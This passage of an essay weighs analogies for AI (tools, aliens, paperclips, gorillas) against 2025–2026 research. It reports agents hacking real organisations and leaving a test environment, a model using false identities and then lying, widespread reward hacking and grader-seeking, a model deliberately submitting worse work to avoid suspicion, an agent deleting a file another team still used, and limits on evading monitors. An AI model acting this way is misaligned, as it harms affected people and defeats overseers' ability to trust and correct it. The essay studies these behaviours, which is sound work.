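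AI also arrives in stages, which gives people a chance to study each system before the next one. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the hope that AI systems will have lesser failures before any that could cause extinction, and that developers will learn from them. They reply that this isn't guaranteed, because nobody knows how suddenly a later system might improve or how it would fail. If Good was right about machines that redesign themselves, the later stages could be very short. Gradual arrival also lets people keep putting off their preparations, because there is no landing day and each new system is only somewhat better than the last.

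None of this weakens the case for preparing for superhuman AI. Its developers can still change its design, so they have more reason to plan ahead than people who could only wait for aliens to arrive.

### Is AI an alien mind?

One of Harari's examples comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to expert commentators, but AlphaGo won the game. Its developers had trained it partly on records of human games, but it still found a move that hardly any expert would have considered. Strange as the move was, Go players were able to study it afterwards and learn to understand it, and professionals now use many ideas that came from programs.

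Unlike visitors from another star, large language models have learned from people, and far more than AlphaGo did. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, stress that developers train these models on text people wrote and then have tens of thousands of workers rate the answers. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants.

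The inner workings of the models are less familiar. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), accept that some of the patterns a model uses internally may not match any human concept. They also note that such models do worst in situations that are new or rare in their training data, and may give no sign that they are in one. Farrell and Shalizi don't think a language model is a mind, alien or otherwise, but their description supports a modest version of Harari's claim. A model can write a letter that reads like a person's through a process very unlike a person's, so the letter is a poor guide to what the model will do in unfamiliar circumstances.

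An AI's mind may be unfamiliar, like an alien's, which is a good reason not to read human motives into it, whether kind or malicious. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't make harm likely, since such a mind could be harmless or even helpful.

People can also use the claim that AI is alien as an excuse to ignore evidence. The blog post *But AI is Different* calls this "disanalogy on demand". For example, if someone argues that people have controlled coerced populations for millennia and could therefore control AI, the reply is that slaves had limited power and broadly human goals, whereas superintelligence would be more capable and more alien. Because nobody has specified the future system, people who argue this way can say it differs in whatever way their argument needs, and no observation of present systems can refute them.

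A commenter called Luci, which describes itself as an autonomous AI agent, replied that the complaint applies to both sides. If nobody can predict an unprecedented system from theory, nobody can confidently group it with slave populations or past technology scares either. Luci concluded that people should be very uncertain, and that with such high stakes this is a reason for caution.

Bartha's idea of a critical disanalogy lets us handle such disputes one difference at a time. Rulers kept control of coerced populations largely because they had better weapons and organisation. Humans would not have that advantage over an AI that surpassed them in both, so "more capable" may be a critical disanalogy. "More alien" doesn't count as one until somebody explains how being strange would help AI escape control.

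The opposite error is to assume that AI must share human limits. A human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and neither limit applies to a data centre. Other limits come from the task itself. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, repeat their prediction that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

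Scott Alexander, a co-author of the forecasting scenario AI 2027, objected that human evolution never selected for the best possible forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that their claim wasn't about biology. They think skilled forecasters with good data and simple software can already get almost all the predictive information out of the evidence, and that the rest is unpredictable. If they are right, the limit applies to any intelligence, however different from ours. They could be wrong, but anyone can test the claim by having AI systems and trained human teams forecast the same events.

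### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote the most influential recent defence of the tool comparison, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under their control, not as a separate species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant.

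Their central argument is that a long chain of events separates a new AI capability from its effects on society. Researchers develop the capability, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each step takes time. Nearly a year after companies first released "thinking" models, hardly anyone was using them. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the problems this causes are obvious.

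In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. Nine years later, according to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and had 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

If AI is a tool in this sense, it seems to follow that responsibility stays with the people who make and use it, that AI spreads slowly enough for society to adapt, and that ordinary regulation can deal with its risks.

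The conclusion about responsibility is the safest, because it would hold even if AI were not a tool. The law often makes dog owners pay for bites and employers pay for harm their staff cause at work, even though dogs and employees act for themselves. Lawmakers can treat AI companies the same way, whatever they think an AI system is.

The claim that AI will spread slowly is more doubtful. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious users, whereas the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. Its example is the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and produced abuse for hours. Its developer took Grok down briefly, and after it returned, millions of people went on asking it factual questions.

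Both sides may be right about different things. The speed at which AI changes medicine depends on ordinary hospitals, but the most reckless user determines how soon a dangerous system gets too much freedom, however cautious everyone else is.

*AI is not normal technology* argues that the effects of AI may well be gradual, at least at first, but that this wouldn't show that AI is the same kind of thing as earlier technologies. Industrial technology, for example, increased the demand for horses for decades before it replaced them.

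On regulation, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend "resilience", meaning that institutions should be able to react quickly to harms that nobody can foresee. They oppose drastic measures that assume superintelligent AI would be hard to control, because they think such measures would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal. Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, observes that their objection is not an argument against laws on harms that generative AI already causes or soon will, such as deepfakes and lost jobs. Regulators and courts learn from each case, so ordinary regulation copes well with repeated harms but badly with a first serious failure that nobody can reverse.

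Narayanan and Kapoor think this is unlikely, partly because many limits on the power of AI lie outside the systems. If the operator of a power station refuses to connect an AI, the AI can't gain access just by improving its own design. But this limit lasts only as long as the operator keeps refusing, even when connecting the AI would save money.

For questions about superhuman AI, however, the argument's most important limit is its time horizon. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They describe a world where people still control AI far more advanced than that of 2025, but they don't claim to know what comes afterwards. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but couldn't have predicted electricity or computers.

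Their account therefore gives reasons to expect AI to remain a tool for a long time. It gives much less reason to think that a system that outperformed the best humans at nearly all cognitive work would still be a tool. They also accept that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong.

### Large models as libraries and markets

Farrell and colleagues compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price reduces what thousands of producers and buyers know about a product to one number, which is useful even though it leaves out nearly all the detail. A large model similarly condenses an enormous amount of text, and it can also rearrange what it has condensed, for example by turning ornate prose into plain language.

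This comparison isn't meant to reassure. Print helped cause the French Revolution. Central banks reduced the financial economy to a few variables, paid little attention to housing, and missed the instability that led to the 2008 crisis. Societies eventually limited the damage from print and markets with libel law, deposit insurance and other institutions, but only because people worked hard to create them.

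Markets and bureaucracies also fit the word "tool" rather badly. None of a market's millions of participants chooses the price of bread or answers for it, whereas a hammer has a user who decides what to hit. If large models are like markets, responsibility for their effects on society is harder to assign than it is with a hammer, because those effects may not be the fault of any particular maker or user.

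Farrell and Shalizi argue that anyone who expects large models to grow into agents with motives of their own has misunderstood what kind of thing they are. That seems right about a model that people only consult, as they would a library catalogue, which lists books but can't buy them. But a developer can connect a language model to a web browser and a payment account, let it choose a step, feed back the result and let it choose the next. Companies now sell such agents. The model inside is still a statistical summary of human writing, but the complete system takes actions that nobody has individually chosen.

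In March 2025 Farrell and colleagues accepted that future AI systems might be more like intelligent agents, but treated that as a separate and distant matter. It is less separate than they thought, because developers build today's agents out of the same large models.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

People were arguing about whether advanced AI would be a tool or an agent long before large language models existed. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012), who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why it would not recommend the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI). The institute wanted to work out how to give a superhuman AI a safe goal before anyone switched one on. Karnofsky imagined 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people checking a design for such an AI and finding no fault in it. He still put the chance of a disastrous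 outcome above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

Karnofsky's alternative was modelled on Google Maps, which compares possible routes, gives each a score and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The software has no reason to trick the driver, because it isn't trying to get anyone to drive anywhere. Karnofsky defined the two kinds of system by their instructions:

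- Both a tool and an agent calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given the data D.
- The tool then explains A to the user, including its likely effects and what the alternatives are.
- The agent then carries out A.

The post *Tools versus agents* illustrates this with an AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI comes up with two plans: kill everybody, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent might carry out the first plan. A tool would show both plans to a person, who would presumably choose the second.

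Karnofsky argued that almost all software could run as a tool, so this should be the default picture of how advanced AI will work. People could also use a very capable tool to study how to build a safe agent.

Under this definition, the tool and the agent share the difficult part, which is finding the best action, so turning a tool into an agent may take only a small change. The tool's safety also depends on its explanation. A plan to cure a disease may run to thousands of steps that no human can check, and the summary has to leave most of them out, so a person could approve the plan without learning that one of the steps would kill people.

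### Why tools become agents

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that even if tool AIs are possible, people won't keep using only them, partly because waiting for human decisions is slow. If human decisions take up half the total time needed to trade, even an infinitely fast trading program can only double the overall speed.

The pressure to remove the human grows as the AI improves. Suppose a company's AI takes 9 minutes to draw up a plan and a person takes 1 minute to check it. Dropping the check reduces the total from 10 minutes to 9, so the company gets 11% more plans in the same time. If a new AI is ten times as fast, it takes 0.9 minutes and the person still takes 1, so dropping the check more than doubles output. If the next AI is ten times as fast again, dropping the check multiplies output by about twelve.

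The checks may also become less useful. When chess players first teamed up with computers in the 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Gwern adds that people who rely on a tool gradually lose the skill to correct it, like drivers who follow their satellite navigation without looking.

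Gwern also thinks that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always limit itself to giving advice, so it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. It can do better when acting helps. For example, researchers who can stop a medical trial as soon as the evidence is clear often need far fewer patients than researchers who must follow a fixed plan. An AI that can choose what to look at next has the same kind of advantage over one that must learn from whatever data people give it.

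Even a seemingly passive tool like Google Maps changes the traffic it reports on, because many drivers follow its directions. Residents of Los Angeles have accused navigation apps of making their streets worse.

The 2023 post *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing generative AI but judged that Gwern was winning, because developers were turning these systems into agents as fast as they could. The market for agents has grown since then, which supports Gwern's prediction about what customers would want.

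People may still be able to prevent the shift from tools to agents, despite the economic pressure for it. Gwern admits that laws and fear of rare disasters may slow the shift or stop it in places, though the pressure will remain. Karnofsky had already considered people who would build agents to gain power over their rivals, and concluded that others should try to stop them from launching unsafe ones. Economic pressure makes voluntary restraint unlikely to last, which strengthens the case for legal restrictions if agents are in fact more dangerous than tools.

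### Three meanings of "tool"

People often misunderstand each other when they discuss AI as a tool, because the word "tool" can describe what a system is, how people use it, or what developers should build.

| What "tool" describes | An example | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| What the system is | "The model predicts text and has no aims of its own" | It pursues a result through steps that nobody gave it |
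| How people use it | "The doctor asks the model and then decides" | The doctor approves whatever it suggests |
| What developers should build | "Companies should make advisers, not agents" | Advisers turn out to be no safer than agents |

People can use something as a tool even if it isn't one in Karnofsky's sense. Farmers used horses to pull ploughs, but a horse has aims of its own and may bolt. An army can use a human spy as an instrument, and the spy can defect. The fact that people use AI to do their work therefore doesn't show that AI is just a tool.

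It is just as easy to mistake an argument about what people should build for a prediction of what they will build. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed thinking of superhuman AI as a large collection of services instead of a single agent with its own goals. This may be a very good plan, but that doesn't show that companies will follow it, and Gwern argues that they have strong reasons not to.

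Narayanan and Kapoor are more open than most about making several claims at once. They present "AI is normal technology" as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation. The claims can still be hard to tell apart, as when Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI "are (and should be) external to those systems". Someone who agrees that the limits should exist still has to check whether they do. If people stop maintaining the limits because they believe AI is normal, the recommendation fails and the description may stop being true.

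### A harmless nature and a harmful use

Superhuman AI could be catastrophic even if it were a tool in the strictest sense, with no aims of its own. A hydrogen bomb has no aims either, and it does only what its user makes it do. An AI that only answered questions could explain how to make a new disease, and it would be most useful to someone who wanted to spread one. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy warn that "the right machine, in the wrong hands, is a disaster", even if the machine is completely benign.

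The 2014 article in The Independent argued that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, and its long-term impact on whether anyone can control it at all. The tool comparison implies that people can control AI, and those who accept it may forget to ask who will have that control.

Perfect obedience would be the danger in some cases. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and clerks, and some regimes have fallen when soldiers refused to fire on a crowd. A ruler with perfectly obedient superhuman tools would need far fewer people.

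## What the behaviour of AI systems says about the five analogies

No ruler can buy perfectly obedient AI yet. In 2025 and 2026, researchers measured how often AI systems break rules, cheat and make mistakes. Their results bear on all five analogies, because each implies something observable.

| Analogy | Prediction | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | AI does only what people direct it to do | It keeps to its instructions even when breaking them would help it finish | It takes important steps that nobody asked for, or that somebody forbade |
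| Paperclips | AI pursues one measure at the expense of everything else | It cheats to raise its score, and its failures all serve the same goal | Its failures are scattered and serve no goal |
| Aliens | AI has abilities and reasons unlike people's | It fails at work that people find easier than the work it does well | Its strengths, errors and excuses resemble people's |
| Ants | AI harms people who are in its way, without malice | It destroys something people need because that helps with its task | It stops or asks when its task would hurt someone |
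| Gorillas | People lose control of AI that is more capable than they are | Such an AI keeps going after people try to stop it | People go on correcting and switching off such an AI |

People who use the analogies rarely state them as predictions, and some would word them differently. The ant and gorilla predictions are about superhuman AI, so today's systems can only partly test them.

### Agents that exceed their orders

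Software that answers one question at a time easily fits the tool prediction. Agents fit it less well, because they choose their own steps and a long task has many steps that nobody specified. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task an AI can handle by its "time horizon", which is the time skilled people typically take to do tasks that the AI completes half the time (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

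The trend in time horizons is more certain than their exact values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the variation between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. As tasks get longer, whoever sets them directs a smaller share of the steps. This alone doesn't refute the tool analogy, since a taxi driver also chooses the route but still goes where the passenger wants. The analogy weakens when an agent does something its user would have ruled out.

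In the summer of 2026, several AI agents hacked organisations or tried to deceive people. In July, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI agents left a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that by early August both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had hacked real organisations during routine safety testing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then described activity directed at real people. According to Semafor's *Anthropic, OpenAI models attempt to fool humans*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos wrote malicious code, used false identities to press a human developer to accept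 it, and later lied, calling it an innocent mistake.

Nobody had ordered an attack on real people, which counts against the tool prediction. But the testers had given the agents offensive hacking tasks and hadn't told them to stay off the internet. The testers also weren't sure when the agents understood that their actions were real, or how far the agents believed the test was fictional. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool could therefore blame the instructions.

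AISI looked into this further before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Other language models simulated the outside world, so Astra couldn't do any real harm. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra took unsanctioned action more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had switched off the filters that normally block such actions, so the results measure what the model attempts, and customers would see fewer of these actions.

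In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested whether better instructions would stop AI models from cheating. Each of 22 models attempted the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The first set didn't mention cheating, the second told the models to solve each task legitimately, and the third listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Under the first set, all but one model cheated. They passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. The strictest instructions cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than they had without the warning.

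So instructions work fairly well on these agents, but they don't settle what the agents will do. Nobody has to tell a hammer twice.

Most of the harm that users report is small. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 public complaints about agents, which it analyses in *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*. The largest category is overeagerness, at 43% of reports. About 79% of the incidents did negligible or minor damage, and 3.4% did severe damage. Nobody has verified the reports, and a language model sorted them. People rarely post about an agent that did what they asked, so the collection can't show how often agents misbehave. Given how widely people use agents, the great majority of sessions must be uneventful.

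"Tool" is a fair description of those sessions, but people conclude from it that users will always be able to direct AI. That conclusion has to hold for the exceptions too, some of which were attacks on real organisations.

### Cheating for a score

Developers train AI systems partly by scoring their work with a program called a grader and making high-scoring behaviour more common. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the intended task, so it is the closest behaviour to the paperclip story that researchers can count.

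The security company Gray Swan began publishing such counts in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models doing ordinary tasks as agents. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the design as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. A run counts as cheating if the agent tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. InternetUA reports some of the rates below.

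| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

How a company trains a model seems to matter a great deal to how often the model cheats. The seven lowest cheating rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models are among the most capable. If single-mindedness simply grew with intelligence, the strongest models would cheat most. The rates of two Gemini 4 models from the same month also differ by more than a factor of two.

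A low rate is good for customers, but it is harder to interpret as evidence about the model's goals. A model whose goal is to do the job and one whose goal is the grader's approval behave identically as long as the grader rewards good work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what the model believes about its grader.

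The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training. They generated thousands of fake documents, such as memos and news articles, and trained two copies of each version on them. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then did coding tasks in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise. Each figure is based on about 300 attempts.

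| Promises broken | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The belief made a difference of 16 percentage points in the early version of the model and 78 in the late version. In one run, the late model recalled that leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, worked out that the grader would still run the tests, and broke its promise. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar result.

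Honesty might be a special case, so the researchers also tested trivial matters of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. They set the grader's supposed preference against the preferences of users or OpenAI's leadership, or against an invented European law. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model followed the grader's preference more often as training went on. Its behaviour changed much less when the conflict was between two of the other three, so the grader in particular had gained influence.

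Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. After another group's training taught OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to reward-hack, the grader's influence on one style choice rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. For the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15 points.

All the evidence about change over time comes from one training run of one model, on fairly short tasks, and the fake documents may have altered the model in unintended ways. The researchers checked several other explanations for the trend, such as later versions being better at absorbing the documents, and none accounted for it.

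A model like the late o3 has acquired a goal that nobody chose, as in Yudkowsky's version of the paperclip story. But the paperclip machine makes paperclips whether or not anyone is watching, whereas the late o3's behaviour depended on what it thought would be rewarded. It kept its promise in 91% of attempts once it believed that honesty would be rewarded. Nobody knows what such a model would do if it believed that nobody was grading it, and this worries Højmark and colleagues more than the broken promises do.

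### Are the failures aimed at anything?

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that the paperclip story assumes a superintelligence would be "supercoherent", pursuing one goal in everything it does. Humans are apparently the most intelligent creatures on the planet, yet they undermine their own plans and change their minds. Sohl-Dickstein called them a "hot mess" and suspected that AI would be incoherent too.

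Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper of which Sohl-Dickstein is a co-author, turned the suspicion into a measurement. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its errors into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always says 90 has a squared bias of 100 and no variance. A model that says 90 half the time and 110 the other half has no bias and a variance of 100. Their errors are equally large, but only the first model errs consistently in one direction. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance its incoherence, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. (For multiple-choice questions they use a version of the formula based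 on probabilities.)

Researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent in their errors on easy questions and more erratic on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear.

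In another experiment the team trained small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. A model trained to copy an optimiser is the kind we would most expect to become a consistent maximiser. But as the models grew, their bias shrank much faster than their variance, which means they learned the right goal before they could pursue it reliably. Averaging many answers to the same question reduced the variance, as expected, but an agent can't do this with irreversible actions such as deleting a file.

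Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently, which drew sharp criticism. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for why models' answers scatter more after long reasoning. On many questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long argument can lead to almost any answer. The scatter would then come from the questions rather than the models.

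Other critics objected to the word "incoherence". By the paper's measure, a model is highly incoherent if its errors are mostly random, even if it makes very few of them and pursues its goals with great skill. Such a model might be extremely dangerous. In the discussion under *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, one of the researchers agreed that the term had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for superintelligence.

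The paper and the evidence of cheating can both be right, because they are about different situations. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks on which the score and the intention matched, so a model had little to gain by pursuing the score instead. They say that where developers specify the training objective badly, the resulting error would come to dominate as models improve, because a better model hits whatever target it has. Højmark and colleagues and Gray Swan studied situations in which the target and the intention differed.

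If both sets of results hold up, neither gives much support to the version of the paperclip story in which a capable model ends up with a random goal unrelated to anything in its training. They give rather more support to the version in which it skilfully pursues a badly chosen measure. Even so, the models in these experiments cheated on tests and broke promises, which is much less extreme than giving up everything else for the measure.

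### Uneven abilities and familiar excuses

The results on ability fit the alien analogy quite well. In METR's tests of November 2026, models were weaker at tasks that required judgement than at coding. When METR had models design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. We would expect an excellent human programmer to have at least one decent idea for testing another programmer. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

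However, the way developers train AI systems explains this unevenness. Training by reward works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and companies have deliberately sought improvement. The pattern may therefore change as training methods do, whereas people who hear "alien" probably think of something more permanent.

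A model can give an ordinary answer for a strange reason. Højmark and colleagues mention an earlier system for detecting pneumonia that had learned to recognise the hospital that took the X-ray instead of the signs of disease, so it could give the same answer as a doctor for a reason no doctor would accept. The explanations language models give in words are also incomplete. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of its internal activity found signs that the model was taking account of a grader in around 5% of sampled episodes, even where it had written nothing about one.

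The models' writing is often very human. AISI used an automated monitor to read the reasoning and actions of models taking cybersecurity tests, and counted a model as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. The monitor may have missed some cases, so AISI treats its cheating rates as minimums. All the models tried to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview acknowledged the rules and made exceptions that it treated as acceptable.

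Højmark and colleagues report an even more familiar case from Anthropic's own account of Claude Mythos. The model had obtained a test's correct answers without permission. It then used a trick many schoolchildren have thought of and handed in deliberately worse work, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

We should expect systems that learned from human writing to sometimes produce human excuses. Researchers caught much of this behaviour by reading what the models wrote, which counts against expecting an AI to be unreadable, but it doesn't show that the models think as people do. Højmark and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning often fails to match its final action, and that a model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning that belief. Someone who reads a model's reasoning will learn a good deal but may still be wrong about what the model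 will do next.

### Harm without malice, and control without a test

One of Gray Swan's scenarios closely resembles Hawking's dam. As Faisal describes it, an agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The agent needn't have been hostile to the other team, because deleting the file served its task of freeing up space.

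This is one example from an artificial test, but destructive actions also make up 17% of the complaints collected in Reward Hacking in the Wild. The example and the complaints support Hawking's modest point that harm doesn't require malice. They give much less support to the idea that a capable AI will disregard people's interests as a dam builder disregards an anthill. Gray Swan counts crossing such boundaries as cheating, and GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in fewer than one run in a hundred. Developers can apparently train an agent to check whether anyone is using something before destroying it, at least in tests of this kind.

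Nobody has yet tested the gorilla analogy's prediction about control, because it concerns AI that surpasses people in the abilities that give humans their power. Current models surpass experts in some fields and fall short in others, and people still train, release and withdraw them.

The nearest thing to a test of the analogies is METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection of cases in which agents did more than they should have. Twenty-five cases involve both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer inspection. No agent in the collection effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case. Some incidents came close in severity to what an agent would need to set up a copy of itself outside its developer's control, but keeping such a copy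 running against a determined effort to shut it down appears to be well beyond what METR has seen agents do.

This is reassuring about those agents, but it doesn't help much in choosing between the gorilla analogy and Boudry and Friederich's comparison with dogs. Both predict that people will control AI that is less capable than they are, so continued control of today's models fits either one.

The human part in making AI is shrinking, though, which matters for the dog comparison because domestication lasts only while people control reproduction. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026. Its central estimate, as summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), was that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research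 probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

People at Anthropic still decide which models to build and release, but when models do much of the work on their successors, those decisions increasingly depend on work that models have done. Neither the gorilla analogy nor the comparison with dog breeding covers this arrangement well, because gorillas had no say in human evolution and dogs don't help breeders plan the next litter.

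### From today's models to superhuman ones

All of this evidence comes from systems that people can test, correct and switch off. Applying it to superhuman AI is also an argument by analogy, with today's models as the source, and Bartha's conditions apply to it as they do to the gorilla analogy.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) claims in its headline that cheating when little is at stake is a sign of worse to come when more is. The inference is good if the same habit produces both kinds of cheating. InternetUA mentions some evidence that it can, an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. The inference is weaker if the low-stakes cheating comes from a badly written test that developers can fix.

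Hopeful inferences need the same scrutiny. If GPT-6.2 Astra rarely cheats because it wants to do the job as its user meant it, a more capable successor with the same goal might be just as well behaved. But if it rarely cheats because it has learned what graders approve of, the reason for its good behaviour would be gone in a superhuman system whose work people couldn't grade, and people may well be unable to grade such work. That would be a critical disanalogy. Gray Swan's 0.8% fits either explanation. Højmark and colleagues have a method that could help to show which is right, but they aren't sure it will keep working, because a more advanced model might notice that somebody had altered its beliefs.

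The argument over *The Hot Mess of AI* ended in a disagreement about how much evidence the paper's results give about superintelligent systems. The critic thought they gave almost none. One of the researchers replied that trends in small AI systems have often continued in much larger ones, and that measuring such trends should predict a superintelligence's errors better than thought experiments do. The record of those trends counts in the researcher's favour. But it mostly shows how quickly errors become rarer, and people could check each prediction when the next model arrived. It is a different question whether a superhuman system's remaining errors would be random or would serve a goal of its own, and a wrong prediction about that might be much harder to correct.

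Even a trend that continues exactly can be misleading about danger. The Decoder reports that AISI warns the consequences of cheating could grow even if the rate stays the same, because more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and more harmful. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of its runs and completes a thousand tasks a day cheats about eight times a day, and people may lose work if those tasks involve tidying up shared files.

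## Experiments on metaphor and analogy in general

Psychologists were studying how comparisons affect people long before the current debate about AI. They have looked at whether comparisons help people understand a problem, change their opinions, and make their judgements more accurate. A comparison can do one of these without the others, so a persuasive one may not improve people's predictions.

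### The general and the tumour

*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) describes a problem in which a patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way, and weaker rays would harm neither. The best answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only four of 50 students thought of this without help.

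Other students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but they are mined so that only small groups can pass safely. The general splits the army into small groups, sends each down a different road, and captures the fortress when they arrive together. When the researchers told 47 students to use this story as a hint, 76% found at least part of the answer.

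The story helped much less without the hint. In another experiment, 27 students memorised three stories, one of them about the general, and then tried the tumour problem. The researchers told 12 of them that one of the stories might help, and 11 of the 12 solved it. Of the 15 who weren't told, three solved it, and probably only one of those three had noticed the connection. The two groups remembered the story equally well.

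These groups were small, but the pattern was consistent. Pedone et al. (2001) report that in Gick and Holyoak's experiments, about 10% of people solved the problem with no story, about 30% after reading one, and roughly another 50% after a hint. Bauernschmidt's Purdue University thesis, *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, also found that the hint made a significant difference.

People sometimes connect an analogy to a problem without being prompted. Christensen and Schunn (2005) found that people who had failed to solve a problem did better after coming across a similar case, though nobody had told them it was relevant. But when Gick and Holyoak let 20 students work on the tumour problem before reading the story about the general, only seven then solved it without a hint.

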